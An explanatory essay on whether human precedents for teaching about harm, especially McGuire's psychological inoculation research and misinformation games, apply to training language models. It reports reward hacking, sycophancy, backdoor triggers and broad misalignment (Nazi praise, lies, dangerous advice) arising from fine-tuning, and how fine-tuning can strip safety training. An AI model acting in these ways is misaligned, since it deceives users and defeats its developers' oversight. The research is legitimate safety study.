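# Human precedents for handling harmful knowledge, and whether they apply to training AI systems

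## The claim that safety requires knowing about harm

Harmful knowledge is information that someone could use to hurt people, or that could mislead the person who learns it. Societies teach some of it. Medical students learn which doses kill, companies pay security testers to break into their computers, and schools teach teenagers about drugs to discourage drug use. Societies also withhold much of it, especially from children, and people have argued for centuries about what to teach and what to withhold.

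Developers of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of it, must also decide how to handle harmful material. Text from the internet includes racial abuse, fraud and laboratory methods for handling dangerous germs. Developers can leave such text in the training data, remove it, or rewrite it to include an explanation. Those who favour leaving it in or explaining it usually rely on the claim that an agent that has never encountered a harm cannot recognise it, resist it or protect others from it.

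A plain version of the claim appeared in December 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper (posting as scasper, 2023) proposed research on models that lack any ability their users do not need. Casper, who later helped lead one of the main experiments on the question, suggested removing both facts, such as the steps for making a weapon of terror, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. A commenter, MiguelDev, asked how models without the ideas behind such information would protect themselves from bad actors. A model that learned only harmless things, MiguelDev wrote, "will become a rabbit, incapable of protecting itself". On this view, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) work because models have had less practice than an ordinary person in using harmful knowledge.

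MiguelDev's limited evidence came from an informal test in which the model GPT-2 XL learned to repeat a shutdown instruction better than GPT-Neo did. MiguelDev attributed this to the larger amount of harmful text in GPT-2 XL's training data, but the two models came from different developers and learned from different collections of text, so many other things could explain the gap. RogerDearnaley, a third participant, suggested keeping bad examples but labelling them as bad. MiguelDev wanted to go further and attach a long instruction to each text on how to use the knowledge in it, arguing that people learn about harm in roughly that way. Much of the argument depends on this comparison with how people learn, which human precedents can help to check.

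### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model can reproduce grammar, facts and many styles of writing. It also picks up the offensive language, biases and falsehoods in its data, as *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning* points out.

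Data filtering takes place before this stage. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical filter, built to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched each document for terms from a list. Documents with two or more went to a classifier, a small model that estimated how likely the text was to be unsafe, and the developers removed those above a threshold. The filter used less than 1% of the computation that training needed. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) combines filtering with recontextualisation, which means rewriting a harmful text to keep its facts and explain its harm.

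A model that has only been pretrained continues text and makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on example conversations and ratings of its answers, and teach it what to refuse. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it for post-training, but anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can also use it, including to reverse the developers' post-training.

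Current models commonly go through both data filtering and safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a filter that removed sexual content and personal data. The developers then trained a separate version of the model on safety principles and merged it with a more capable version by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. They left filters for individual harms to future training runs. A model described as "filtered for safety" may therefore still have been trained on a great deal of text about how people hurt each other.

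Researchers attack the model to find out whether any of this worked. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that the model complies with. Calculating it requires a set of requests, a method of attack, and a judge to decide whether the model complied. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model.

That simple fraction can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates can be compared only when they estimate the same quantity and each test measures it properly. The number of attempts alone can change the result a great deal. If a request succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts and counts any success will get through with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The choice of judge also matters. An attack may fail because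 the model refuses or because it tries to help and produces nonsense, and a judge that looks only for phrases of refusal will count the nonsense as a success.

### The case for never learning

The opposing claim is that nobody can extract from a model what it never learned. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning* argues that because fine-tuning rewards or corrects a model's outward behaviour, it does little to remove the underlying knowledge, which can resurface. The post cites work in which as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training. On this view, a model for high-stakes use should have only the knowledge its task requires.

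O'Brien and colleagues tested the claim directly. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no loss on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier defences, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

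Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

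Both experiments used models far smaller than those companies now sell. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when it was placed in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find what its training left out. A commenter on the forum post, aog, had pointed out that dangerous knowledge can be assembled from many documents that are harmless individually, such as biology and computer science textbooks, which leaves a filter no single document to remove.

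MiguelDev was asking about more than resistance to extraction. A model can be unable to explain how to grow a pathogen and still believe a swindler. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues strongly supports the claim that missing facts are hard to recover, but it does not show whether a sheltered model would notice that someone was deceiving it. The researchers suspect that the need to "understand" harm applies to propensities such as toxicity and not to precise knowledge.

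### Three senses of knowing a harm

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "know", which can mean being aware of a harm, being able to recognise it, or being able to carry it out. Phishing is the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up their passwords. Most office workers, for example, know that phishing exists, but fewer can pick a good fake out of a full inbox, and very few could run a successful campaign.

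Whether safety requires knowing about harm depends on what "knowing" means. Hardly anyone would deny that a protector must know that a harm exists. It is also plausible that a protector must be able to recognise instances of it, though how many examples this takes, and how realistic they must be, is unsettled. The claim that a protector must be able to carry out the harm is much stronger. It may be true of a security tester, who has to break in to show that a door is weak, but it is false of most people who avoid being robbed. The rabbit is a poor illustration of this stronger claim too, because a rabbit escapes a fox by noticing it in time, without being able to hunt.

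RogerDearnaley made a similar distinction in the forum discussion, between facts and skills. For the small share of facts that are dangerous in themselves, such as the blueprint of an atomic bomb, leaving them out of the training data seemed to RogerDearnaley the best guarantee. Skills were harder, because recognising deceit and deceiving are separate but overlapping skills, and RogerDearnaley could not see how to filter a training set to weaken the second without risking the first. The difficulty is real, since someone who reads a collection of fraudulent letters learns both what fraud looks like and how to write it.

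Philosophers have distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do it since Gilbert Ryle's work in 1949. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a comparable split inside models. After they disabled a tiny fraction of the parameters, models largely stopped producing harmful answers but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. However, those models had already been trained on harmful text, so the result shows that the two abilities can be separated once a model has both. It doesn't show whether a model could learn to recognise harm without that exposure.

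Rathi and Radford come closer to that second matter. They tested the worry that a model must know about a harm to refuse it, using models trained on data with the medical tokens removed. These models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Yet a simple classifier reading their internal activity could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as it could with unfiltered models. The researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The models with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. A model trained with whole documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

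So a model can learn to decline a subject it has barely been trained on, apparently by detecting that the subject is unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, two fields within the area removed from their training data, and the researchers conclude that filtering does not allow fine control over several removed subjects at once. That may be enough for a developer who wants the model to refuse everything in an area. But a developer who wants it to help the nurse and refuse the poisoner needs it to make distinctions within the area, so in this case the claim that safety requires knowledge remains largely persuasive.

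### Reasoning from human precedents

People who cite vaccination or medical training to support exposing models to harm are arguing by analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, even if the elements have little in common. This similarity can lead people to apply conclusions from the familiar case to the new one.

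The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out argument by analogy in three steps. A known case, the source, resembles a new case, the target, in certain respects. The source has some further feature. Therefore the target probably has that feature, or one like it. Here the source is a group of people who learned about a harm, the target is a language model, and the further feature is that learning about the harm made them safer.

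Counting resemblances does not show whether such an argument is good. In the encyclopedia's example, "has the same colour as" behaves logically just like "is the same length as", but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to think that equal line segments do, because the logical likeness has nothing to do with gathering. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the result, and required that no essential part of that causal story be known to be missing from the target. Her causal condition is arguably too strict in general, since good analogies in mathematics involve no causes, but it is the right requirement for a question about what training does to a learner.

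Even a good analogy is usually only a reason to test its conclusion. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine and saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. Human precedents can likewise give researchers a reason to run experiments on models, but the experiments have to settle whether the precedents apply.

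Four questions help to find out whether the causes at work in a human precedent are also present when a developer trains a model.

1. **What exactly do people learn?** They may learn that a harm exists, how to recognise it or how to carry it out. A precedent in which people learned to recognise a harm gives little support for teaching a model to carry it out.

2. **What accompanies the exposure?** A warning, a rebuttal or a teacher's explanation may do most of the work. If so, the precedent supports explained text and offers no defence of leaving raw text in the training data.

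3. **Who is selected and supervised?** Some occupations choose their members, train them for years and watch them afterwards. Their good conduct may owe more to these arrangements than to the knowledge, and a model that reads the same textbooks receives only the knowledge.

4. **What happens when it fails?** A hospital can suspend a doctor, and a school can drop a lesson that made pupils more curious about drugs. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. Once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies.

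## Psychological inoculation against persuasion

Psychological inoculation is a method of protecting a belief against persuasion. People first see weakened arguments against the belief, with replies, so that they can resist stronger ones later. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the method around 1960 by analogy with vaccination. School programmes and online games about fake news have since drawn on it, and developers of language models have borrowed the name for a training method, inoculation prompting.

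Inoculation theory concerns people who have never had to defend their beliefs. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire argued that people tend to protect their beliefs by avoiding counterarguments and seldom by collecting reasons in favour. This leaves them very confident, but very easy to sway with a strong counterargument. McGuire compared their "aseptic" environment of ideas to being raised without germs. MiguelDev has much the same worry about the rabbit, but McGuire had a way to test it.

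His tests used cultural truisms, which are beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone hears them questioned. If avoiding challenges to a belief leaves it weak, truisms should be the weakest beliefs.

*Sixty Years Later* (2023), a replication of his first experiment by Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, describes the two parts of the treatment. The first is threat, the discovery that a belief is open to attack, which is supposed to motivate people to prepare. A warning can produce it, as can simply seeing an unexpected objection. The second is refutation, in which people read weak objections along with the reasons they fail. Psychologists call such a message a refutational defence. A supportive defence contains only arguments for the belief, as an ordinary lesson might.

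### McGuire's 1961 experiment

McGuire gave 168 students at the University of Illinois a two-hour session, which he presented as a trial of a test of "analytic thinking ability". The students read passages about health, underlined the main point of each paragraph, and at the end rated their agreement with four truisms on a scale from 1 to 15. The truisms were that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, see a doctor every year and brush their teeth after every meal, and that penicillin had greatly benefited mankind.

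Each passage was about 600 words long. The supportive defences developed two arguments for a truism. The refutational defences opened by describing the truism as obviously true, then mentioned two misguided objections to it and refuted them. One defended yearly check-ups by answering the objections that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. The attacks developed two objections in detail, with what looked like factual evidence. Some students read an attack that used the objections they had seen refuted. Others read an attack that used new ones, such as that check-ups would turn people into hypochondriacs and lead them to put off seeing a doctor when symptoms began.

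The table gives average belief when the defence came before the attack. The row for both defences averages the two orders in which students read them.

| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

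An attack lowered belief in the truisms by 2.5 points when there was no defence. After a refutation, an attack using the arguments it had refuted left belief only 0.28 points below the untouched level, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An attack using new arguments lowered belief as much after the refutation as it would have with no defence. Students who had read both kinds of defence lost about half as much belief to new arguments as they would otherwise have lost.

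McGuire's explanation is that a refutation weakens the particular arguments it answers and also jolts people out of their complacency. They then want reasons for their belief, and the supportive passage supplies some. Without the jolt, they treat the supportive passage as obvious and take little from it.

The supportive defence on its own raised belief more than any other treatment, to 13.48, but gave no reliable protection against the attack that followed. This matters for evaluating any teaching method, because a researcher who measured belief only before the attack would have picked the worst of the four defences McGuire tried.

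Oddly, students in the table who read a refutation and faced no attack averaged 11.30, lower than both students who had read nothing and those who read the refutation and then an attack with the same arguments. This may be noise, since some of the groups had only 24 members and McGuire did not find that refutation reliably changed belief by itself. It could also mean that mentioning objections creates a little doubt.

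McGuire had expected the order of the messages to matter, but it made little difference, at least in that one session. When the refutation followed an attack that used the same arguments, belief was 12.31, about the same as when the refutation came first.

### Protection against new arguments

The failure against new arguments conflicted with earlier work from the same laboratory. Demetrios Papageorgis and McGuire had reported that refuting some counterarguments protected a belief against others. Their abstract, which the Center for Public Interest Communications' *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021) quotes, describes the aim as "a generalized immunization effect". According to McGuire, the study found substantial resistance to new arguments, though less than to the refuted ones.

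McGuire thought timing explained the difference. One of the two earlier studies that found wider protection had left two days between defence and attack, and the other had left a week, whereas in the 1961 session the attack followed at once. He reasoned that people who have never defended a truism need time to find reasons for it, so protection against new arguments should grow for a while after the refutation and then fade as the motivation wears off. The success of the combined defence fits this account, because the supportive passage gave students reasons immediately. But McGuire proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment did not vary the delay.

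He also noted limits to his findings. When beliefs were openly controversial, he expected people to be keener on supportive arguments and perhaps to avoid refutations that reminded them of the other side's case. Because all his attacks were authoritative-sounding texts that the students had to read, he warned that the findings might not apply to persuasion by friends or to messages that people choose for themselves.

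### The replication sixty years later

Inoculation became one of the best-known theories of persuasion without anyone repeating its first experiment. One reason to repeat it was that McGuire's papers reported too few statistics for later researchers to include them in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Fransen and colleagues also found that only about half the experiments in the main meta-analysis had compared inoculation with a supportive defence, the comparison the theory depends on. Meanwhile, the idea had reached public policy. In 1988 the US Department of Justice described the drug education programme DARE as a way to "inoculate" young people against peer pressure.

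Their replication included 679 students at three Dutch universities. Each student read inoculation messages, supportive messages or nothing about two truisms, then faced a strong attack on them two to seven days later. One truism was about the benefits of antibiotics and used McGuire's original texts. The other was that investing in education is important.

| Treatment | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
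|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supportive defence | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

The results follow the same pattern as McGuire's. Inoculation reduced the fall in students' scores after the attack, and the supportive defence did not protect them. The benefit was modest in absolute terms, since the inoculated students finished only about half a point above the others on a 15-point scale.

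Belief straight after the treatment was also reliably lower in the inoculation group than in the supportive group, though the difference from the untreated group could be due to chance. Inoculation reduced the fall in belief by 0.82 points compared with no treatment, but 0.22 of those points came from the inoculation group's lower start. Some of the doubt raised by McGuire's odd figure of 11.30 therefore remains. A lesson that brings up objections may slightly weaken belief at first, while making it more resistant later.

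For education, belief fell 1.74 points after inoculation and 3.04 with no treatment. For antibiotics, it fell 1.06 and 1.40 points, too close to count as a difference, although inoculation still did better than the supportive defence. Fransen and colleagues suggest that texts more than sixty years old may have lost their credibility. The aseptic environment may also have changed. In a pilot test, none of McGuire's original truisms reached an average of 13, the researchers' threshold for a truism. In the main study, they had to exclude 188 students whose belief in at least one statement was below 10. Because they did this after the treatment, the exclusions may have affected the three groups differently.

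The original experiment attacked beliefs with the same arguments that its messages refuted. The replication therefore strengthens the evidence for what was already the best-supported part of the theory, but it doesn't show how far protection extends to new arguments.

### From particular arguments to general techniques

New false claims appear daily, too often for anyone to refute each one in advance. Since the late 2010s, researchers have therefore tried teaching people the techniques that many false claims share. The best-known attempt is the online game *Bad News*, which its designers hoped would act as a "broad-spectrum vaccine". Players build a following on an imitation social network by spreading misinformation, and collect badges for six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and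 Higham, 2025) reports that more than a million people have played it.

Fransen and colleagues doubt that technique training is the same treatment as McGuire's. His messages addressed a belief people already held and were meant to make them think of reasons for it. Technique training gives people no particular belief to defend and aims only to help them recognise manipulation. A person can recognise that a message is misleading and still be influenced by it.

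*Bad Vaxx*, a game about vaccine misinformation, falls between the two, since it teaches general techniques within a single subject. Its four villains represent emotional storytelling, fake expertise, the idea that natural things are better, and conspiracy theories. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomised trials of the game with 2,326 people in the United States. The game had two versions with the same lessons. Players fought the villains in one version, and in the other they became the villains' apprentices and helped to spread misinformation. A control group played nothing, and everyone then rated how manipulative a set of social media posts seemed.

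The main outcome was discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of manipulative posts and of ordinary ones. Across the three trials, playing the good character improved discernment by 0.31 standard deviations and playing the villain's apprentice improved it by 0.16. An effect of 0.31 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen player of the good character would score higher than a randomly chosen non-player about 59% of the time.

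The good version appears to work better, but no single trial found a significant difference in discernment between the two. In two of the three trials, though, players of the good version were more discerning than the apprentices about what they were willing to share. Even on a cautious reading, the results bear on what a learner must know, since people who practised the harm were not detectably better at recognising it than people who practised the defence.

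The third trial tested what players had learned. Both groups of players named the right manipulation technique about 53% of the time, against 47% in the control group. They did not become measurably better overall at telling true statements from false ones. This makes sense, since the game contains few facts about vaccines, but it means players could still miss a false claim made in a calm, plain style. All these tests came directly after a game of about 15 minutes, and Appel and colleagues measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do share.

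### Better judgement or more distrust

People can become better at rejecting false news by learning to tell it from true news or by starting to doubt everything. Only the first is discernment. The second might do harm, because most of the news people see is true.

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, a set of methods that goes back to studies of wartime radar operators. Suppose a reader believes 84% of true headlines and 50% of false ones. After a training game the same reader believes 69% of the true headlines and 31% of the false. Belief in falsehoods has dropped by 19 points, which looks like success. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart, written d′, is

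d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Before the game d′ is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. Afterwards it is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0. The reader has only become harder to convince, a change known as a shift in response bias. Subtracting one percentage from the other does not solve the problem, because that gap has grown from 34 points to 38 with no change in ability.

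*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied a more flexible version of this method to five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players became more inclined to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

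The developers' side has since replied with far more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Its authors include Sander van der Linden, a developer of *Bad Vaxx*, and Stephan Lewandowsky, another leading inoculation researcher.

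Their involvement doesn't make the analysis wrong. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, an outside commentary, Stafford praises its open data and preregistration (fixing the research plan in advance). But he notes that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them won't remove it. Stafford also points to a study by a separate team, Hoes and colleagues (2024), who collected their own data and found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

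An earlier meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues (2023) also supported inoculation, but Seabrooke and colleagues note that it mixed games with other formats. In the studies that appeared in both this meta-analysis and the critical re-analysis, belief in real news mostly fell.

Some of the disagreement may come from the role each game gives the player. In *Bad News*, the player always spreads misinformation. In all three *Bad Vaxx* trials, people who played the good character rated ordinary posts as slightly less manipulative than the control group did, while those who played the villain's apprentice rated them as slightly more manipulative. Neither group differed reliably from the controls, but in the largest trial the two groups of players did differ from each other. General distrust is therefore a poor explanation for the results of the good version, though it could still explain some of the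 results of games that cast the player as a villain.

#### Two recent null results

One of the strongest findings in favour of *Bad News* came from India, where 1,002 adults became clearly better at telling true headlines from false after playing it. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues, two of whom wrote the critical re-analysis, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants' ability to tell true headlines from false was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Their general suspicion did not change reliably either, which gives little support to the theory that the game breeds distrust. The repeat study had no control group, used only eight headlines in each test, and was too small to detect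 a very slight benefit.

The second null result concerns *Cranky Uncle*, a game in which players learn the tricks of a cartoon relative who denies scientific findings. Earlier evaluations of its vaccine edition in Africa were positive, but they only compared players before and after the game. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* (Vasiliadis, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that had helped to develop the vaccine edition. They assigned 198 people to play an Arabic version of the game or watch a video about climate change. On an 18-point test of discernment, the players averaged 10.2 and the viewers 9.7 immediately afterwards, and 10.1 and 9.8 three weeks later. Neither difference was reliable, and trust in vaccines was almost identical in the two groups immediately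 afterwards.

Twenty-six people assigned to the game dropped out before or during play, compared with three in the video group. The trial cannot rule out a small benefit, because it lost so many players and relied on a six-question test written for the study. It does show that a game may achieve much less when people play it unsupervised, in a community it was not originally designed for.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why *Bad News* might fail to improve judgement. It gives players little practice in recognising reliable news, which good judgement also requires. Some of the warning signs it teaches also appear in reputable newspapers, whose coverage can be highly polarised. And people often judge headlines by intuition, which explicit rules may do little to improve. If these explanations are right, players need examples of both reliable and unreliable news, and feedback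 when they misjudge it.

There is some evidence that such correction helps. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added practice with feedback after the games. According to figures given by Seabrooke and colleagues, in that experiment with 2,558 people, the game alone made players more suspicious but no more discerning. With the exercises, suspicion rose less and discernment improved, but only by 0.06 standard deviations.

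### How long the protection lasts

Most of these experiments test people within minutes of the treatment. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, that followed people for about a month.

The first used a written message about climate change. Participants estimated what share of scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists are divided. The average estimate fell from 84% to 80% among participants who had no preparation, but rose from 85% to 92% among those who read the inoculation message before the petition. The inoculated group's advantage over the control group was 0.74 standard deviations immediately afterward, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

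The effect of *Bad News* faded faster. It was large immediately, at 0.78, but after nine days it had fallen to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant. These figures measure how reliable people found misleading posts and don't account for how they rated honest ones, so the critics' objection applies to the large initial effect as well. A short video about manipulative emotional language had a smaller initial effect, 0.30, but it was still 0.23 after 29 days.

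Maertens and colleagues then tested booster doses, given about nine days after the first treatment. For the video, they compared a repeat of the original, a reminder of how to recognise manipulative language, and a repeated warning about the threat of misinformation alone. After 29 days the effect was 0.44 with the reminder, 0.25 with the repeat, 0.26 with the warning and 0.23 with no booster. The repeat and the reminder improved people's recall of the lesson, but the warning improved neither their recall nor their motivation to resist. A second game, given as a booster, did not produce a reliable effect at 29 days.

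These results shift the theory's emphasis from motivation to memory. In McGuire's account, threat motivates people to look for reasons of their own, and their protection against new arguments builds up as they do so. Maertens and colleagues found that what people remembered of the lesson predicted its lasting effect better than their motivation did, and that protection faded roughly as memories do. They conclude that there is little support for a delayed benefit.

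That conclusion may be a little too strong. In the climate experiment, where they defended a specific belief, they measured it immediately and then after eight days, so they would have missed a peak at two days, one of the intervals in the studies McGuire cited. They also did not repeat McGuire's comparison between refuted and new arguments. They do show that one dose wears off, and that a second works best when it repeats the substance of the lesson.

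Broader inoculation also seems to be weaker. Maertens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation against specific content had larger effects than inoculation against general techniques. They suggest that specific messages are easier to remember and that people more readily recognise the attacks those messages prepared them for.

### What the theory requires of a learner

In the part of McGuire's experiment that most resembles unexplained exposure, students read detailed arguments against something true, with no reply, and came away 2.5 points less sure of it. Inoculation was meant to prevent that loss of confidence. The experiment therefore doesn't support leaving raw conspiracy theories or fraudulent letters in a model's training data. Recontextualised text, which explains the harm it describes, is much closer to what the protected students read.

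Even then, the learner needs an existing belief to protect. McGuire's students already accepted the truisms that the refutations defended. A model at the start of pretraining has no such beliefs, and a refutation might be its first encounter with both the claim and the objection. The supportive arguments, which did so little alone, may matter more for such a learner. They were also what helped the students resist new objections when they had no time to think of their own reasons.

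People can look for such reasons in the days after a lesson, as McGuire supposed they did. A model does nothing between one training document and the next, so its developers would have to put the reasons into the text. They would also have to test the model with attacks that the text never mentions. Someone trying to get around a model's safety training can invent a new approach, and refutation alone gave McGuire's students no protection against new arguments.

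## Inoculation prompting in language models

Developers use inoculation prompting to stop a language model from generalising too broadly from training examples of bad behaviour. They add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour to each example, train the model on these examples, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. The method shares its name with McGuire's treatment but addresses a different problem, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

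### Emergent misalignment

A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers or the interests of its users. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues produced one by fine-tuning a model on examples in which a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, unasked and without warning. Afterwards the model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

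The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scores each answer, and researchers report the share of answers that score below a threshold.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Neither set produced broad misbehaviour on the standard questions. The assistant's answers were identical in the two insecure sets, so the difference in behaviour had to come from the users' requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that a model can interpret insecure code written for a class without treating the assistant as malicious. The stated purpose of harmful material can therefore change what a model learns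 from it.

Later work has reproduced the main effect, though its size varies. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on insecure code raised misalignment by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a general alignment test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models from Alibaba. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a team that found no effect in a smaller Qwen model.

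### A worked example

Two teams published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025, both with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the technique with a harmless example.

1. They took short maths problems and used a model to rewrite the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The aim was to teach a second model the capitals without the Spanish.
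2. They placed the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every problem, and left the problems and answers alone.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples in the usual way.
4. They removed the instruction and gave the model ordinary requests on other subjects.

The model replied in English, often in capitals. Without the added instruction, the same examples taught it to use both Spanish and capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in normal type. In a repeat with a small Qwen model, 75% of replies were in capitalised English when the test prompt asked for concise answers, compared with 35% for a plainer prompt. The training data contained no replies in capitalised English.

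Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment by training models on three sets of examples: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made models broadly misaligned. Adding a single instruction during training, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced this effect. After training, the models still wrote insecure code even without the instruction.

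They also tried the method on a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Half of the 12,000 training examples contained a trigger phrase and insecure code, and the rest contained secure code. They added an instruction that the assistant was malicious only when "an unusual token" appeared, and this made the trigger largely ineffective. A developer could therefore use the method without knowing the trigger, but would need to suspect that one existed.

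In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) wanted models to keep learning a useful skill from flawed examples, and tested this on four tasks.

| Task | Unwanted lesson | What the added instruction told the model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Passing the visible test without solving the problem | Make the code work only on the given test | 0.57 |
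| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with users who are wrong | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving high scores to any review that mentions ambience | Reviews about ambience have higher scores | 0.90 |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Insulting people | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | 0.69 |

The method reduced the unwanted behaviour on all four tasks and mostly preserved the skill. In the coding task, two of the four instructions left a model better at writing correct programs than before training, even though every training example contained a cheating solution. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions. Warning the model only during testing generally helped less than asking for the unwanted behaviour during training.

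The last column of the table shows how closely an instruction's success as an inoculation matched how strongly it produced the behaviour before training. Developers can use this relationship to choose an instruction in advance, but it did not hold for one model that had never learned to follow instructions.

### Why asking for bad behaviour can prevent it

The usual explanation of why inoculation prompting works is based on how training changes a model. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct next token a probability p. The push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model, which would normally answer in English, gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.02. The loss is then 3.9 and the push is 0.98. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability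 to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1 and the push to 0.1. The capital letters are still improbable, so training mostly teaches the model to use them.

The same idea may explain why training on insecure code causes misalignment. A model that normally acts as a helpful assistant is unlikely to write code that seems malicious. Training can make such code more likely by making the assistant more malicious everywhere. If an instruction already describes the assistant as malicious, the code is more likely from the start, so training should change the assistant's general character less.

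This account predicts that the instruction must describe the behaviour to work, and the experiments mostly support this. Tan and colleagues found that instructions about malice or about subtle errors in code worked, but a closely matched one that mentioned only code did not. In another experiment, they taught a model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the instruction "You are Alice", and Bob kept speaking Spanish. Without the earlier lesson about Alice, the same instruction failed and Bob switched to German, which shows that the instruction depended on what the model had already learned.

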